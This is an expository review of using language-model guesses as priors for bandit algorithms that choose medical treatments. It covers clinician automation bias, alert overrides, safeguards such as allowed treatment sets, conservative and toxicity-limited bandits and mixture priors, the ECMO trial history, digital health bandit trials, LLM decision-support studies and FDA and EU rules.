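Most proposals for using language models in medicine leave the final decision to a doctor, who can see the patient and may know things that are not in the record. But people tend to accept automated advice even when other information contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, tested this under fairly favourable conditions. The doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically, and they could ignore the advice. Each diagnosed six written cases with optional suggestions from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. If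 the correct suggestions had the same effect in both groups, the loss on each misleading case was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

Experience helps clinicians reject wrong suggestions, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest, as a good language model's suggestions would.

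Evidence that helps doctors accept good advice can also make bad advice more persuasive. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 doctors answered questions before and after seeing the system's answer and its sources, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When doctors had been right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought the sources did not support the system, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought the sources did. The difference is large, but it comes from only 48 cases. Explanations may not protect doctors from bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

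The size of the bias varies a good deal. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from an AI system. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) and corrected their own mistake in 29. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical test could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but such a test would not detect a few doctors repeating a rare but serious mistake.

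#### Too many warnings

A detector's flags are useful only if the doctor acts on them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that doctors override a median of 87% of drug-interaction alerts. At one medical centre, a new system averaged 48 alerts per admission, and a later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew it and introduced more selective rules, which reduced alerts by 75%.

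Overriding an alert can be reasonable. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 60% of alerts about treating high blood pressure, most often because they planned to measure it again. But if doctors overrode 87% of the flags in the worked example without distinguishing correct flags from incorrect ones, they would act on only about 5 of the 40 correct flags. The other 35 or so implausible suggestions would still reach patients, along with the 10 that the detector missed, for a total of about 45 of the original 50.

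One remedy is to interrupt the doctor only for the most dangerous problems and show the rest less prominently. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that such tiered alerts have worked at single sites. If a language model suggested a dose that broke a hard limit, that would justify an interruption, while disagreement among ten of its answers might not.

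Doctors may have to review thousands of suggestions if the language model advises on every patient, but if it supplies a prior once, a few specialists can spend an afternoon checking each number before the first patient arrives.

### Detectors inside a learning system

None of these detector studies used a bandit to choose treatments. The tests of semantic entropy and of challenges to unanimous answers used exam questions, as did Machcha and colleagues. Gu and colleagues used hospital records, but their model did not learn from the outcomes of its suggestions. Hospitals have used rule-based alerts and clinician review for years, mostly to check doctors' orders.

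Some systems described earlier come closer. In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, a bandit gave less weight to a language model whose predictions had been inaccurate, but it was tested on news and mushroom data. Karine and Marlin let a language model block a bandit's messages, but tested this only with simulated users. The two sepsis systems screened suggested doses with a numerical model or a simulator, but both studies estimated the results from old records.

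These gaps matter because a detector inside a bandit affects what the bandit learns. A false alarm on an exam question takes up some of a doctor's time, but in a trial it may also keep a patient from receiving a treatment whose effects are still unknown. If the 95 false flags in the worked example fall on all the drugs at random, the bandit learns a little more slowly. If they all fall on one new drug, because the reference database has no entry for it or the language model's answers about it vary, patients may never receive that drug. The bandit would then have no outcomes showing that the flags were wrong.

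## Limiting the harm when a wrong suggestion gets through

A bound on regret limits the total loss over many patients, but an algorithm can stay within it and still seriously harm one of them. Suppose a proof limits a bandit's regret to 20 responses over 1,000 patients. The bandit could reach that limit by giving 200 patients a drug with a response rate 10 percentage points below the best one's, or by giving 20 patients a useless drug when the best one would have cured them all. The average loss is 2 percentage points in both cases, but the harm to each affected patient is much greater in the second.

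Detectors miss some bad suggestions, so a hospital needs safeguards that limit the damage when one gets through. Regret doesn't measure how severe that damage is, since it would still be 20 if half of those 20 patients died of an overdose.

### Removing treatments in advance

The simplest safeguard is to let the bandit choose only from an allowed set, the treatments that a given patient may receive. Doctors and pharmacists write the rules for excluding treatments before the first patient arrives, and software applies them to each patient's record.

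The rule that Shufaro and colleagues left out of their 5-fluorouracil simulation would remove every dose above a ceiling that depends on the patient's level of the enzyme DPD. The simulation used eight doses, from 1,600 to 3,600 milligrams per square metre of body surface. For example, if the doses were evenly spaced and a patient's ceiling were 2,000, only the two lowest doses would remain.

If the rule is right and the test result is on record, a removed dose can't reach the patient, whatever probability the language model gives it. Removing doses also speeds up learning. Going from eight equally likely doses to two lowers the upper limit on regret by about 71% under Russo and Van Roy's formula.

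However, a mistake in the rules can last indefinitely. Suppose the best drug helps 70% of patients and the next best helps 60%, but an outdated warning excludes the best one. Then, on average, 100 fewer patients in every 1,000 respond. As with false flags on a new drug, the bandit gets no outcomes that could reveal the mistake. Its regret may even appear to stop growing if the hospital measures regret against the best drug the rules allow.

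The rules can also exclude every treatment. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) considers up to 196 combinations of blood pressure treatments and permits no treatment when all of them break the rules. That may be acceptable for a patient with mildly raised blood pressure, but a patient with sepsis would need a doctor to decide immediately. The study also applies its rules to predicted blood pressure, so a wrong prediction could let through a treatment that lowers a patient's pressure too far.

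### Keeping the total close to standard care

An allowed set can't help if every option looks safe and one of them simply doesn't work. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, deal with this by using an existing option as a safety net. Their example is a company that can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue while it tests new web pages. In medicine, the existing option would be standard care. If standard care helps a share p₀ of patients, the algorithm must satisfy

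sum of the success rates of the treatments given so far ≥ (1 − α) × p₀ × t

after every patient t. Here α is the share of standard care's results that the hospital is willing to give up.

Suppose standard care helps 50% of patients and α is 10%, so the average success rate must stay at or above 45%. Each patient on standard care adds 0.05 to a reserve. A new drug with no data might help nobody, so trying it on one patient could use up 0.45 of that reserve. The algorithm therefore gives standard care to the first nine patients and can give the new drug to the tenth. Even if the drug is useless, the expected number of successes among the ten is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, which meets the required 0.45 × 10. About one patient in ten then gets the new drug until its results are good enough to raise the lower end of its confidence interval.

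The hospital chooses the probability, such as 95%, that the inequality holds after every patient. But the inequality limits only the total loss. Over 1,000 patients, it allows 50 fewer responses than standard care's 500, and it does not protect the tenth patient from receiving the new drug if that drug is useless.

When the new drug is good, this protection keeps some patients from getting it. If the drug helps 70% of patients, an ordinary UCB algorithm that knew standard care's success rate would give the drug to everyone. With the simplest confidence intervals in the paper, set at 95%, the conservative version gives standard care to about 740 patients before the reserve stops limiting its use of the drug. About 148 fewer patients respond as a result. With narrower intervals, suited to outcomes that are either success or failure, about 135 patients would get standard care and about 27 fewer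 would respond.

Wu and colleagues prove that some extra regret is unavoidable in the worst case. For K new treatments, it is of order K / (α × p₀), so halving α doubles it. Their algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of this minimum. A cruder plan would give everyone standard care until the reserve could cover any later loss. Ignoring constants, that would multiply the usual regret limit by 1 / (α × p₀), which is 20 in the example.

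A language model's guess should not count towards the reserve. If the algorithm treated a predicted response rate of 70% as data from a large trial, it could give the new drug to the first patient.

Later work changes what the limit covers. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) allows standard care to differ from one patient to the next, as it does in practice. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to actual outcomes, so bad outcomes that occur by chance also count against the reserve.

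### A limit for each patient

Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, apply the limit to each patient separately, so good results for earlier patients can no longer offset a risky treatment for a later one. Each treatment must, with high probability, have an expected outcome above a threshold. They suggest that this could make bandits more acceptable in clinical trials. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) set the threshold at a fixed share of what standard care would achieve, which would be 45% in the example.

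The algorithm has to explore in small steps instead. If doctors can mix two treatments and the effects simply add up, the first patient could get 90% of the standard treatment and 10% of the new one. Even if the new treatment does nothing, that patient still has a 45% chance of responding. Later patients can get more of the new treatment as evidence for it builds up. Khezeli and Bitar prove that regret over T patients grows no faster than order √T × log T, which is close to the best possible without the limit.

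This doesn't work for two drugs that doctors can't combine. Giving the new drug to one in ten patients at random produces the same average, but each patient who receives it bears the full risk. The limit also applies only to the expected outcome, so if that outcome is whether the tumour shrinks, a drug can meet the threshold and still occasionally kill someone.

### Limits on side effects

Dose-finding trials often track side effects separately. In *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe a bandit algorithm called SEEDA that looks for the most effective dose while keeping average toxicity below a limit. They simulated a trial of 900 patients with six doses and a toxicity limit of 35%. The two highest doses harmed 45% and 60% of the patients who received them.

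SEEDA gave those two doses to 17% of patients, compared with 46% for Thompson sampling without a toxicity limit. But the average toxicity under Thompson sampling works out at 32%, which is also within the limit. Low toxicity among patients on the weaker doses offsets high toxicity among the rest, so the trial would have met a limit on average toxicity even though nearly half the patients got a dose that was too toxic.

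SEEDA also keeps a dose available until the data strongly indicate that it is too toxic. The paper describes admissible doses as meeting the toxicity limit with high confidence, but the formula only requires the lowest toxicity consistent with the data to meet it. The algorithm starts by trying every dose once, including the most toxic.

A stricter rule would require evidence of safety. In *A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing* (2026), a dose stays available only if the probability that its toxicity is below 45% is high enough and it passes a similar test for benefit. If no dose passes, that part of the trial stops. The required probability can't be too high at the start, though. With a flat prior and no patient data, the probability that toxicity is below 45% is 45%, so requiring 90% would rule out every dose before the trial began.

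A trial can also combine benefit and safety in one score. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Kanrar, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one Thompson sampler for each and adds the results with chosen weights. In its simulations, Thompson sampling that considered only benefit did worse on safety than assigning doses at random. The combined version did best on safety and gave up some benefit. But a weighted sum lets a large benefit offset a serious harm. The design also gives every arm a minimum chance of selection, which keeps the final statistics reliable. Kanrar and colleagues recommend 10%, so every patient has at least a 10% chance of getting the least safe arm.

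#### When to stop

*Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a score to choose the dose but a separate test to decide whether to stop the trial. *Evidence-to-Decision (E2D)* (2026) gives a stopping rule for cancer trials in which the highest acceptable toxicity is 30%. The trial stops if at least five of the first 12 patients have unacceptable side effects. The table shows how often this rule and a stricter version would stop the trial.

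| True toxicity | Stops at five of 12 | Stops at four of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 21% |
| 30% | 28% | 51% |
| 40% | 56% | 77% |
| 60% | 94% | 98% |

Under the published rule, a drug that harms 40% of patients has a 44% chance of continuing after the first 12 patients. The stricter rule would halve that chance but would stop about one acceptable drug in five. Neither rule is much use against rare harms, because a reaction that affects one patient in 100 has an 89% chance of not appearing among 12 patients.

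Delayed results weaken a stopping rule further. In Kanrar and colleagues' simulations, results arrive ten patients late, so 22 patients would have started treatment by the time the results for the first 12 were complete.

Combining groups of patients can also mislead. *Toxicity Monitoring Rule for a Two-Cohort Phase II Clinical Trial* (2026) shows that pooling makes a trial more likely to stop for one group when the other has more side effects. Pooling can also hide a small group at high risk. If a drug harms 80% of patients in a group that makes up 5% of the total, and 15% of everyone else, it harms about 18% of patients overall, which is well below the limit.

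### Limiting the prior's influence

The safeguards so far restrict which treatments patients receive. A hospital can also limit how much a language model's guess affects the choice. The simplest way is to cap the prior weight, but the hospital will then abandon good drugs more often.

A mixture prior can adjust to the results. It combines the language model's guess with a vague prior:

prior = ω × (language model's prior) + (1 − ω) × (vague prior).

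*bayprior* (2026), which describes software for building priors from expert opinion, gives the vague part a weight of 20% in its worked example. The weights then change with the data. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, give the formula:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under the guess) / (probability of the data under the vague prior).

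If the results are much less likely under the guess than under the vague prior, the guess loses weight. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch between outside evidence and new data prior–data conflict.

In the earlier example, a language model predicts that a new drug helps 70% of patients, and this prediction counts as much as data from 20 patients. The table compares using the prediction alone as the prior with a mixture of 80% prediction and 20% flat prior.

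| Results on the new drug | Share still on the guess | Estimate, guess alone | Estimate, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 80% | 70% | 66% |
| 14 of 20 respond | 92% | 70% | 70% |
| 8 of 20 respond | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 0 of 5 respond | 12% | 56% | 19% |

If the older drug helps 50% of patients, a greedy rule with the mixture abandons a useless new drug after two failures, while the guess alone would take nine. If the new drug helps 40%, the rule switches after about 20 patients instead of 40. A moderate error takes more patients to correct than a large one because a result of 8 in 20 is only slightly surprising if the guess is right.

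Mixing in a vague prior has a drawback when the guess is right. A drug that helps 70% of patients still fails the first two it is given to 9% of the time, and the greedy rule would then drop it for good. With the guess alone, the chance of ever dropping it was about 1 in 2,000. Mixing also generally lowers the prior's effective sample size, as *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) points out, so it works partly as a cap on that size.

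The vague prior can be too wide to take weight away from a wrong guess. Ratta and colleagues tested one with a standard deviation of 10⁵⁰ for an outcome that varies by about 1 between patients. Such a prior puts almost all its probability on absurd values, so the guess always fits realistic results better. In their test, the guess kept all the weight no matter how badly it conflicted with the data, a problem known as Lindley's paradox. They also show that a very wide prior can work if its weight is chosen to match its width. A flat prior on a response rate avoids the extreme case because the rate can only be between 0 and 100%.

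A mixture prior can't reduce the weight on a language model's guess until data conflict with it. If the model underrates a drug so badly that nobody takes it, those data never arrive and the guess keeps its weight. If the model recommends an overdose, the data reveal the error only after a patient has been injured.

### Checking a policy before patients depend on it

Examining a treatment rule, or policy, before anyone uses it can reveal some mistakes. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) does this for sepsis, using a model built from about 17,000 patient records. The model has 716 clinical conditions, 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, and estimated probabilities of moving from each condition to the next. Once a policy assigns one combination to each condition, software can calculate the exact probability of any event in the model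 without simulating patients.

The best possible policy in this model keeps 87.5% of patients alive, and the worst keeps 63.3% alive. Gross trained a policy that matched the best survival rate, but further checks showed that it relied mainly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours, which was the most important input in 93.4% of conditions. Gross warns that the policy may only be continuing or adjusting the last dose, which could fail when earlier doses are a poor guide to how ill a patient is.

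Researchers can also use the method to answer specific safety questions, such as how likely the policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure. For a bandit with an allowed set, it would be useful to have a simpler check in which software goes through every modelled combination of patient features to confirm that none leads to a forbidden dose.

These calculations are exact only for the model, whose records date from 2001 to 2012. During training, Gross also used a shield, a program that replaced any action that was not optimal in the model. An error in the model would therefore affect both the shield and the later check. The method also requires a fixed policy. A bandit changes its policy as it learns, so a hospital would have to update it in batches and check each new version. Gross did not test a language model.

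### How the safeguards affect one another

A language model's prior can keep a stopping rule from triggering when it should. Suppose the model predicts that a drug harms 10% of patients, this prediction is given the weight of 20 patients, and five of the first 12 real patients have serious side effects. The observed rate is 42%, but the combined estimate is (2 + 5) / (20 + 12), or 22%, so a rule that stops use of the drug at 30% would not trigger. A hospital can avoid this by basing the stopping rule on real outcomes and a vague prior, even if the bandit uses the language model's prior to choose treatments.

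The algorithm should restrict its choices to the allowed set last, after any other step that could change the treatment. If it did this first and then gave every arm a minimum 10% chance of being chosen, it could bring back a forbidden dose.

Exclusions can also distort what the bandit learns. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and each helps 40% of patients with kidney disease and 60% of those without it. A quarter of patients have kidney disease. The rules forbid drug A for them, so they all take drug B, and the other patients are split evenly between the two drugs. The observed success rate will be 60% for drug A and 52% for drug B. A bandit that ignores kidney function would wrongly favour A for patients without kidney disease.

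*On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2019) describes treating trial patients well and identifying the right dose as somewhat opposed goals. The conflict is more general, because every safeguard that keeps patients away from an uncertain treatment also reduces the evidence about it. Safeguards based on outcomes also miss harms that appear late or go unrecorded, so doctors need a separate way to report them and suspend a treatment.

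### One patient and five safeguards

Suppose a woman with colorectal cancer has a partial DPD deficiency, but nobody has tested her for it. With very high confidence, a language model recommends 3,600 milligrams of 5-fluorouracil per square metre, the highest of the eight doses.

The allowed set excludes this dose only if its rules cover missing tests. A rule that lowers the maximum dose after a positive test doesn't protect this patient, because she has no result on record. A rule that treats untested patients as deficient excludes the dose until she is tested.

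A formal check could have found that gap before the system treated anyone, but only if its model included untested patients with the deficiency. If the model leaves out enzyme status, the policy passes the check and such a patient can still get the dose.

How well the mixture prior protects this patient depends on earlier patients' results. If the first five on the highest dose all missed the target exposure, the language model's guess will have lost most of its weight, and the bandit will probably choose a lower dose for her. If she is the first patient, the guess keeps its full 80% weight. Good results in earlier patients would put her at greater risk, because they would add weight to the guess even though most of those patients had normal enzyme levels.

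A conservative bandit with an empty reserve gives the patient the standard dose instead of following the language model's suggestion. But the standard dose is based on her body surface area and isn't adjusted for the enzyme, so it may also be too high for her. If the reserve is large enough, the bandit can give her the highest dose.

The toxicity rule can't protect her during the first cycle. If she has a severe reaction, it counts toward the five that would stop the trial for later patients.

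## Prospective studies and the rules that apply

No published study appears to have used a language model's guess to start a bandit that then chose treatments for real patients. In some studies, an algorithm learned from participants' responses but started without a language model. In others, a language model advised clinicians, but no algorithm learned from the outcomes. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* reports the largest live test of a language-model prior, which involved readers of online comics.

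### A bandit and a language model in one programme

Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, came closest. For four weeks, they sent people a daily message encouraging exercise, and 54 of the 93 who enrolled took an active part. Each participant's message came from one of five methods, chosen at random each day. In the combined method, Thompson sampling picked one of four types of message, such as one about the benefits of exercise, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the message to suit what the participant had reported that day. Participants rated each message from 1 to 5.

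| Who chose the type of message | Who wrote it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Fixed template | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Fixed template | 2.76 |
| Language model | Language model | 3.79 |
| Language model with the participant's history | Language model | 3.89 |
| Bandit | Language model | 3.79 |

Messages written by the language model scored about a point higher than the templates, but they were also longer, which may explain part of the difference. The bandit made little difference to the ratings. The study did not use the language model to set the bandit's starting estimates, so it provides no evidence about priors. It also did not measure how much people walked.

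### The dispute over ECMO

In medicine, the classic dispute over how quickly a trial should favour one treatment began in 1985, when Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported a trial of ECMO in newborns with failing lungs. ECMO is a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The researchers assigned each baby to a treatment by drawing a ball from an urn, which started with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. They then added a ball for the treatment the baby had received if the baby survived, or for the other treatment if the baby died.

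The first baby received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional care and died, which raised the odds that the next baby would receive ECMO to three to one. The next ten babies all received ECMO and survived. Only one baby had received the treatment that looked worse, which supporters could cite as a benefit, but critics could object that one baby is too few for a comparison. If the treatments were equally good and one of the 12 babies was going to die anyway, there was a one in 12 chance that it would be the one on conventional care.

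A second trial, in Boston, assigned babies to the two treatments with even odds until four babies in one group had died. By then, four of the ten babies on conventional care had died, and none of the nine on ECMO. Doctors gave the next 20 babies ECMO, and 19 survived. The researchers had asked for consent only from parents whose babies were to receive ECMO, which caused a separate dispute. A British trial published in 1996 assigned 185 babies with even odds throughout, and 54 of 92 died on conventional care and 30 of 93 on ECMO. At the ECMO group's death rate, about 24 more of the babies on conventional care would have lived.

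The Michigan trial favoured the right treatment, but it produced too little evidence to convince other doctors. A confident prior could make this worse. The odds in Michigan reached three to one after two babies, but a language model's guess given the weight of 20 patients can produce far more extreme odds before the first patient arrives. One remedy is to reserve a fixed share of patients for standard care. I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial begun in 2010, did this while shifting other patients towards the experimental drugs that were working best for their type of tumour.

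### How health programmes handled the cold start

Most bandits used with real participants have chosen messages, reminders or exercise goals, so a bad early choice did little harm. Their designers still had to choose the algorithm's starting assumptions.

The team behind Oralytics, an app that prompts people to brush their teeth, began with data from an earlier study. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), that study tracked 32 people's brushing for 28 days but sent them no messages. Its data could therefore show how people usually brush but not whether a prompt would help. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that the team then ran a pilot version of the algorithm with ten participants.

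*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the main trial, which enrolled 79 people for 70 days each. Twice a day, a form of Thompson sampling decided whether to send each person a prompt. The algorithm started from a prior and updated every Sunday, using pooled data from all participants. About five people joined every two weeks, so later participants benefited from what the algorithm had learned from earlier ones. The team had expected pooling to help because each person provided only 140 decisions. When they re-ran the trial in simulation, pooling raised the average brushing score only slightly, to 69.7 from 69.4 with a separate bandit for each person.

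Trella and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had really learned by comparing its estimates with simulations in which prompts had no effect. In some situations, the comparison supported learning. For example, prompts seemed to help in the evening if a person had been brushing poorly and had received few prompts. In another situation, the estimates had risen steadily during the trial, but the simulations often produced the same pattern by chance.

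The trial's server also went down twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 people the first time and 24 the second. Each phone stored a schedule of future prompts, so the app could keep using it during an outage. If the system could not build a new schedule, it chose whether to send each prompt with even odds. Choosing at random is harmless for a reminder to brush, but a system choosing drugs would need to fall back on standard care or a doctor's decision.

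Other programmes began with a period of measurement. In HeartSteps V2, which suggests short walks, participants wore an activity tracker for a week before the app made any suggestions. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports early results for eight people. Compared with that first week, seven walked more in the half hour after each decision time, and the average gain across all eight was 125 steps. The study had no comparison group, so the gain can't be attributed to the algorithm's learning. Patients who need treatment immediately also can't wait for a week of measurement.

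Real data can provide a warm start if someone has already collected enough. Wang, Sporrel and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning to Send Reminders at Right Moments in Smartphone Exercise Application*, used records of about 440,000 runs by more than 10,000 people to train an initial policy in simulation. They then tested the policy for one week, after three weeks without reminders, and analysed data from seven participants. Two-thirds of that week's exercise sessions began within five hours of a reminder. But the app could send 14 reminders a week, so these periods could cover most of the day, and many sessions would have fallen within them by chance.

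Hotta, Kytö and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Glucose Management With AI*, designed a bandit to start with moderate choices and use prior knowledge about how people respond. Each of its 60 arms combined a carbohydrate limit for a meal with a length of walk afterwards, and the first choices were to be between 20 and 60 grams of carbohydrate and 10 to 20 minutes of walking. In a small test of a simplified version, six healthy participants had a 23% better glucose response on average with personalised recommendations than with random ones. The policy changed only once, so the test provides little evidence about continued learning, and none of the participants had diabetes.

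A pilot can also be larger than the trial it prepares for. Caro, Nguyen and Lipman (2025), in *Automated Personalized Goal Setting for Individual Exercise Behavior*, planned to calibrate a bandit on a week of data from 800 students before testing it on 500. A pilot that large is feasible for exercise goals but not for a rare disease, which has too few patients. A language model's guess might be most useful there for the same reason.

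The largest of these trials shows how hard it is to prove that learning helps. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to receive no messages, random messages, messages based on a survey, or messages chosen by a learning algorithm. After two months, the group with the learning algorithm had gained 210 more steps a day than the group without messages, about 4% of the starting average. It had gained 147 more steps a day than the group with random messages, but that difference could have been due to chance. The analysis left out 43% of the people assigned, mostly because they did not meet the activity limit or had too little step data.

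### Language models advising clinicians

Clinics have tested language models on much more serious decisions, but without a bandit algorithm. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during each visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must read a red warning before continuing, but still makes every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool across 39,849 patient visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult, or about one treatment error avoided in every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference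 that was not statistically significant. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025 and randomly gave 52 of 103 clinicians access to AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions or deaths to the tool.

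Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and judged 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians ignored 23% of the warnings and followed another 57% only in part. The experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. Clinicians here often failed to use good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. A bandit that recorded the advice as the treatment given would therefore learn from false data.

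NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) emphasizes that clinicians made better decisions with the tool. The evidence is that experts who read 2,000 records more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group.

A study in Nigeria gives a reason for caution about such ratings. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked community health workers at two clinics to write a care plan for each patient and then revise it after reading a language model's feedback. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. The workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of 660 visits. Academic doctors who saw only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients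 saw little or no improvement.

The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. The feedback led workers to drop unnecessary malaria tests but also to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

These results matter for choosing which outcome a bandit should learn from. If it learned from ratings of written notes, it could favor advice that improves the notes without helping patients. Learning from treatment failure would avoid this problem but would be very slow. A trial that split patients evenly would need about 10,800 in each group to distinguish a failure rate of 2.0% from one of 1.5% by the usual statistical standards.

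### Justifying a prior to a regulator

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on trials that use priors, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. The guidance deals mainly with the analysis used to decide whether a drug is safe and effective. FDA asks companies to fix the prior before the trial, describe every source behind it, explain why they excluded other sources, and show that they did not select only favourable studies.

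FDA also wants to know how much the prior could influence the result. Companies should calculate the prior's effective sample size (the prior weight in the earlier examples) across the range of plausible outcomes. They should also simulate what happens if the data contradict the prior, including when the drug has no effect, and repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors. For example, a company may want to use results from adults in a trial on children. At full weight, the adult results could be enough to declare success regardless of the children's results, so FDA recommends giving the adult results less weight. Mixture priors are among the methods it lists.

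An estimate taken directly from a language model would be hard to defend under this guidance. The model can't reliably identify the studies behind the estimate, so nobody can check whether the estimate leaves out a failed trial. If statisticians combined it with published trials that were in the model's training data, they would count the same patients twice. It would be better to use the model to find relevant trials and have statisticians build the prior from those. The FDA usually prefers data on individual patients because they show how similar the earlier patients were to the new ones.

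Researchers could also use the language model's prior only to choose treatments, and a nearly flat prior for the final analysis. That would keep the model's prior out of the estimate of the drug's effect, but it would still influence which patients received the drug. The protocol would therefore need to specify both priors. If the system consulted the model for each patient, the protocol would also need to fix the model's version, since an update could change the advice during the trial.

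### When the software is a medical device

In the United States, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, the software must work with medical information rather than analyse images or signals from the body. It must also advise health professionals rather than patients, and let those professionals review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the software. A tool that suggests a drug and shows the relevant trial results might qualify, but a bandit that itself assigns the drug would not, nor would an app that advises patients directly from glucose-sensor readings.

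A regulated device that keeps learning will come to differ from the version the regulator reviewed. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test them, and what risks the changes bring. Once FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Weekly updates to the estimated success rates of eight approved doses might fit such a plan. Adding a ninth dose or switching to a different language model would probably require a new application unless the plan already covered it.

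European rules place most software that guides treatment in a risk class that requires assessment by an outside body. The EU AI Act then counts such software as high-risk, which adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Manufacturers can describe in the first assessment how the software will learn later, much as in the American plan. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies the high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 August 2028, so developers need to confirm which date is in force.

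### When learning from patients becomes research

Doctors routinely learn from treating patients without seeking ethics committee approval. US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A hospital's review of its own results to improve its service may fall outside that definition. Using a bandit to vary treatments and find out which works best will usually fall inside it, especially if the hospital plans to publish. Under European law on drug trials, a study counts as a clinical trial if, for example, a protocol assigns the treatment in advance and this is not normal practice. Assignment by an algorithm that is still exploring would normally meet that condition.

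Safeguards in studies of AI advice can vary with the design. Penda ran its first comparison as a quality improvement study, with approval from an ethics committee. For the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues obtained written consent from both patients and clinicians, and excluded 570 patients whose clinicians had not consented. In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues kept the language model's advice out of care, and a doctor treated every patient independently.

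American ethics committees can waive consent if a study carries minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver. A study that varies when reminders are sent might qualify, but not one that varies the dose of a chemotherapy drug. Patients with severe sepsis may be unable to consent. The US exception for emergency research is narrow and requires researchers to consult the community beforehand.

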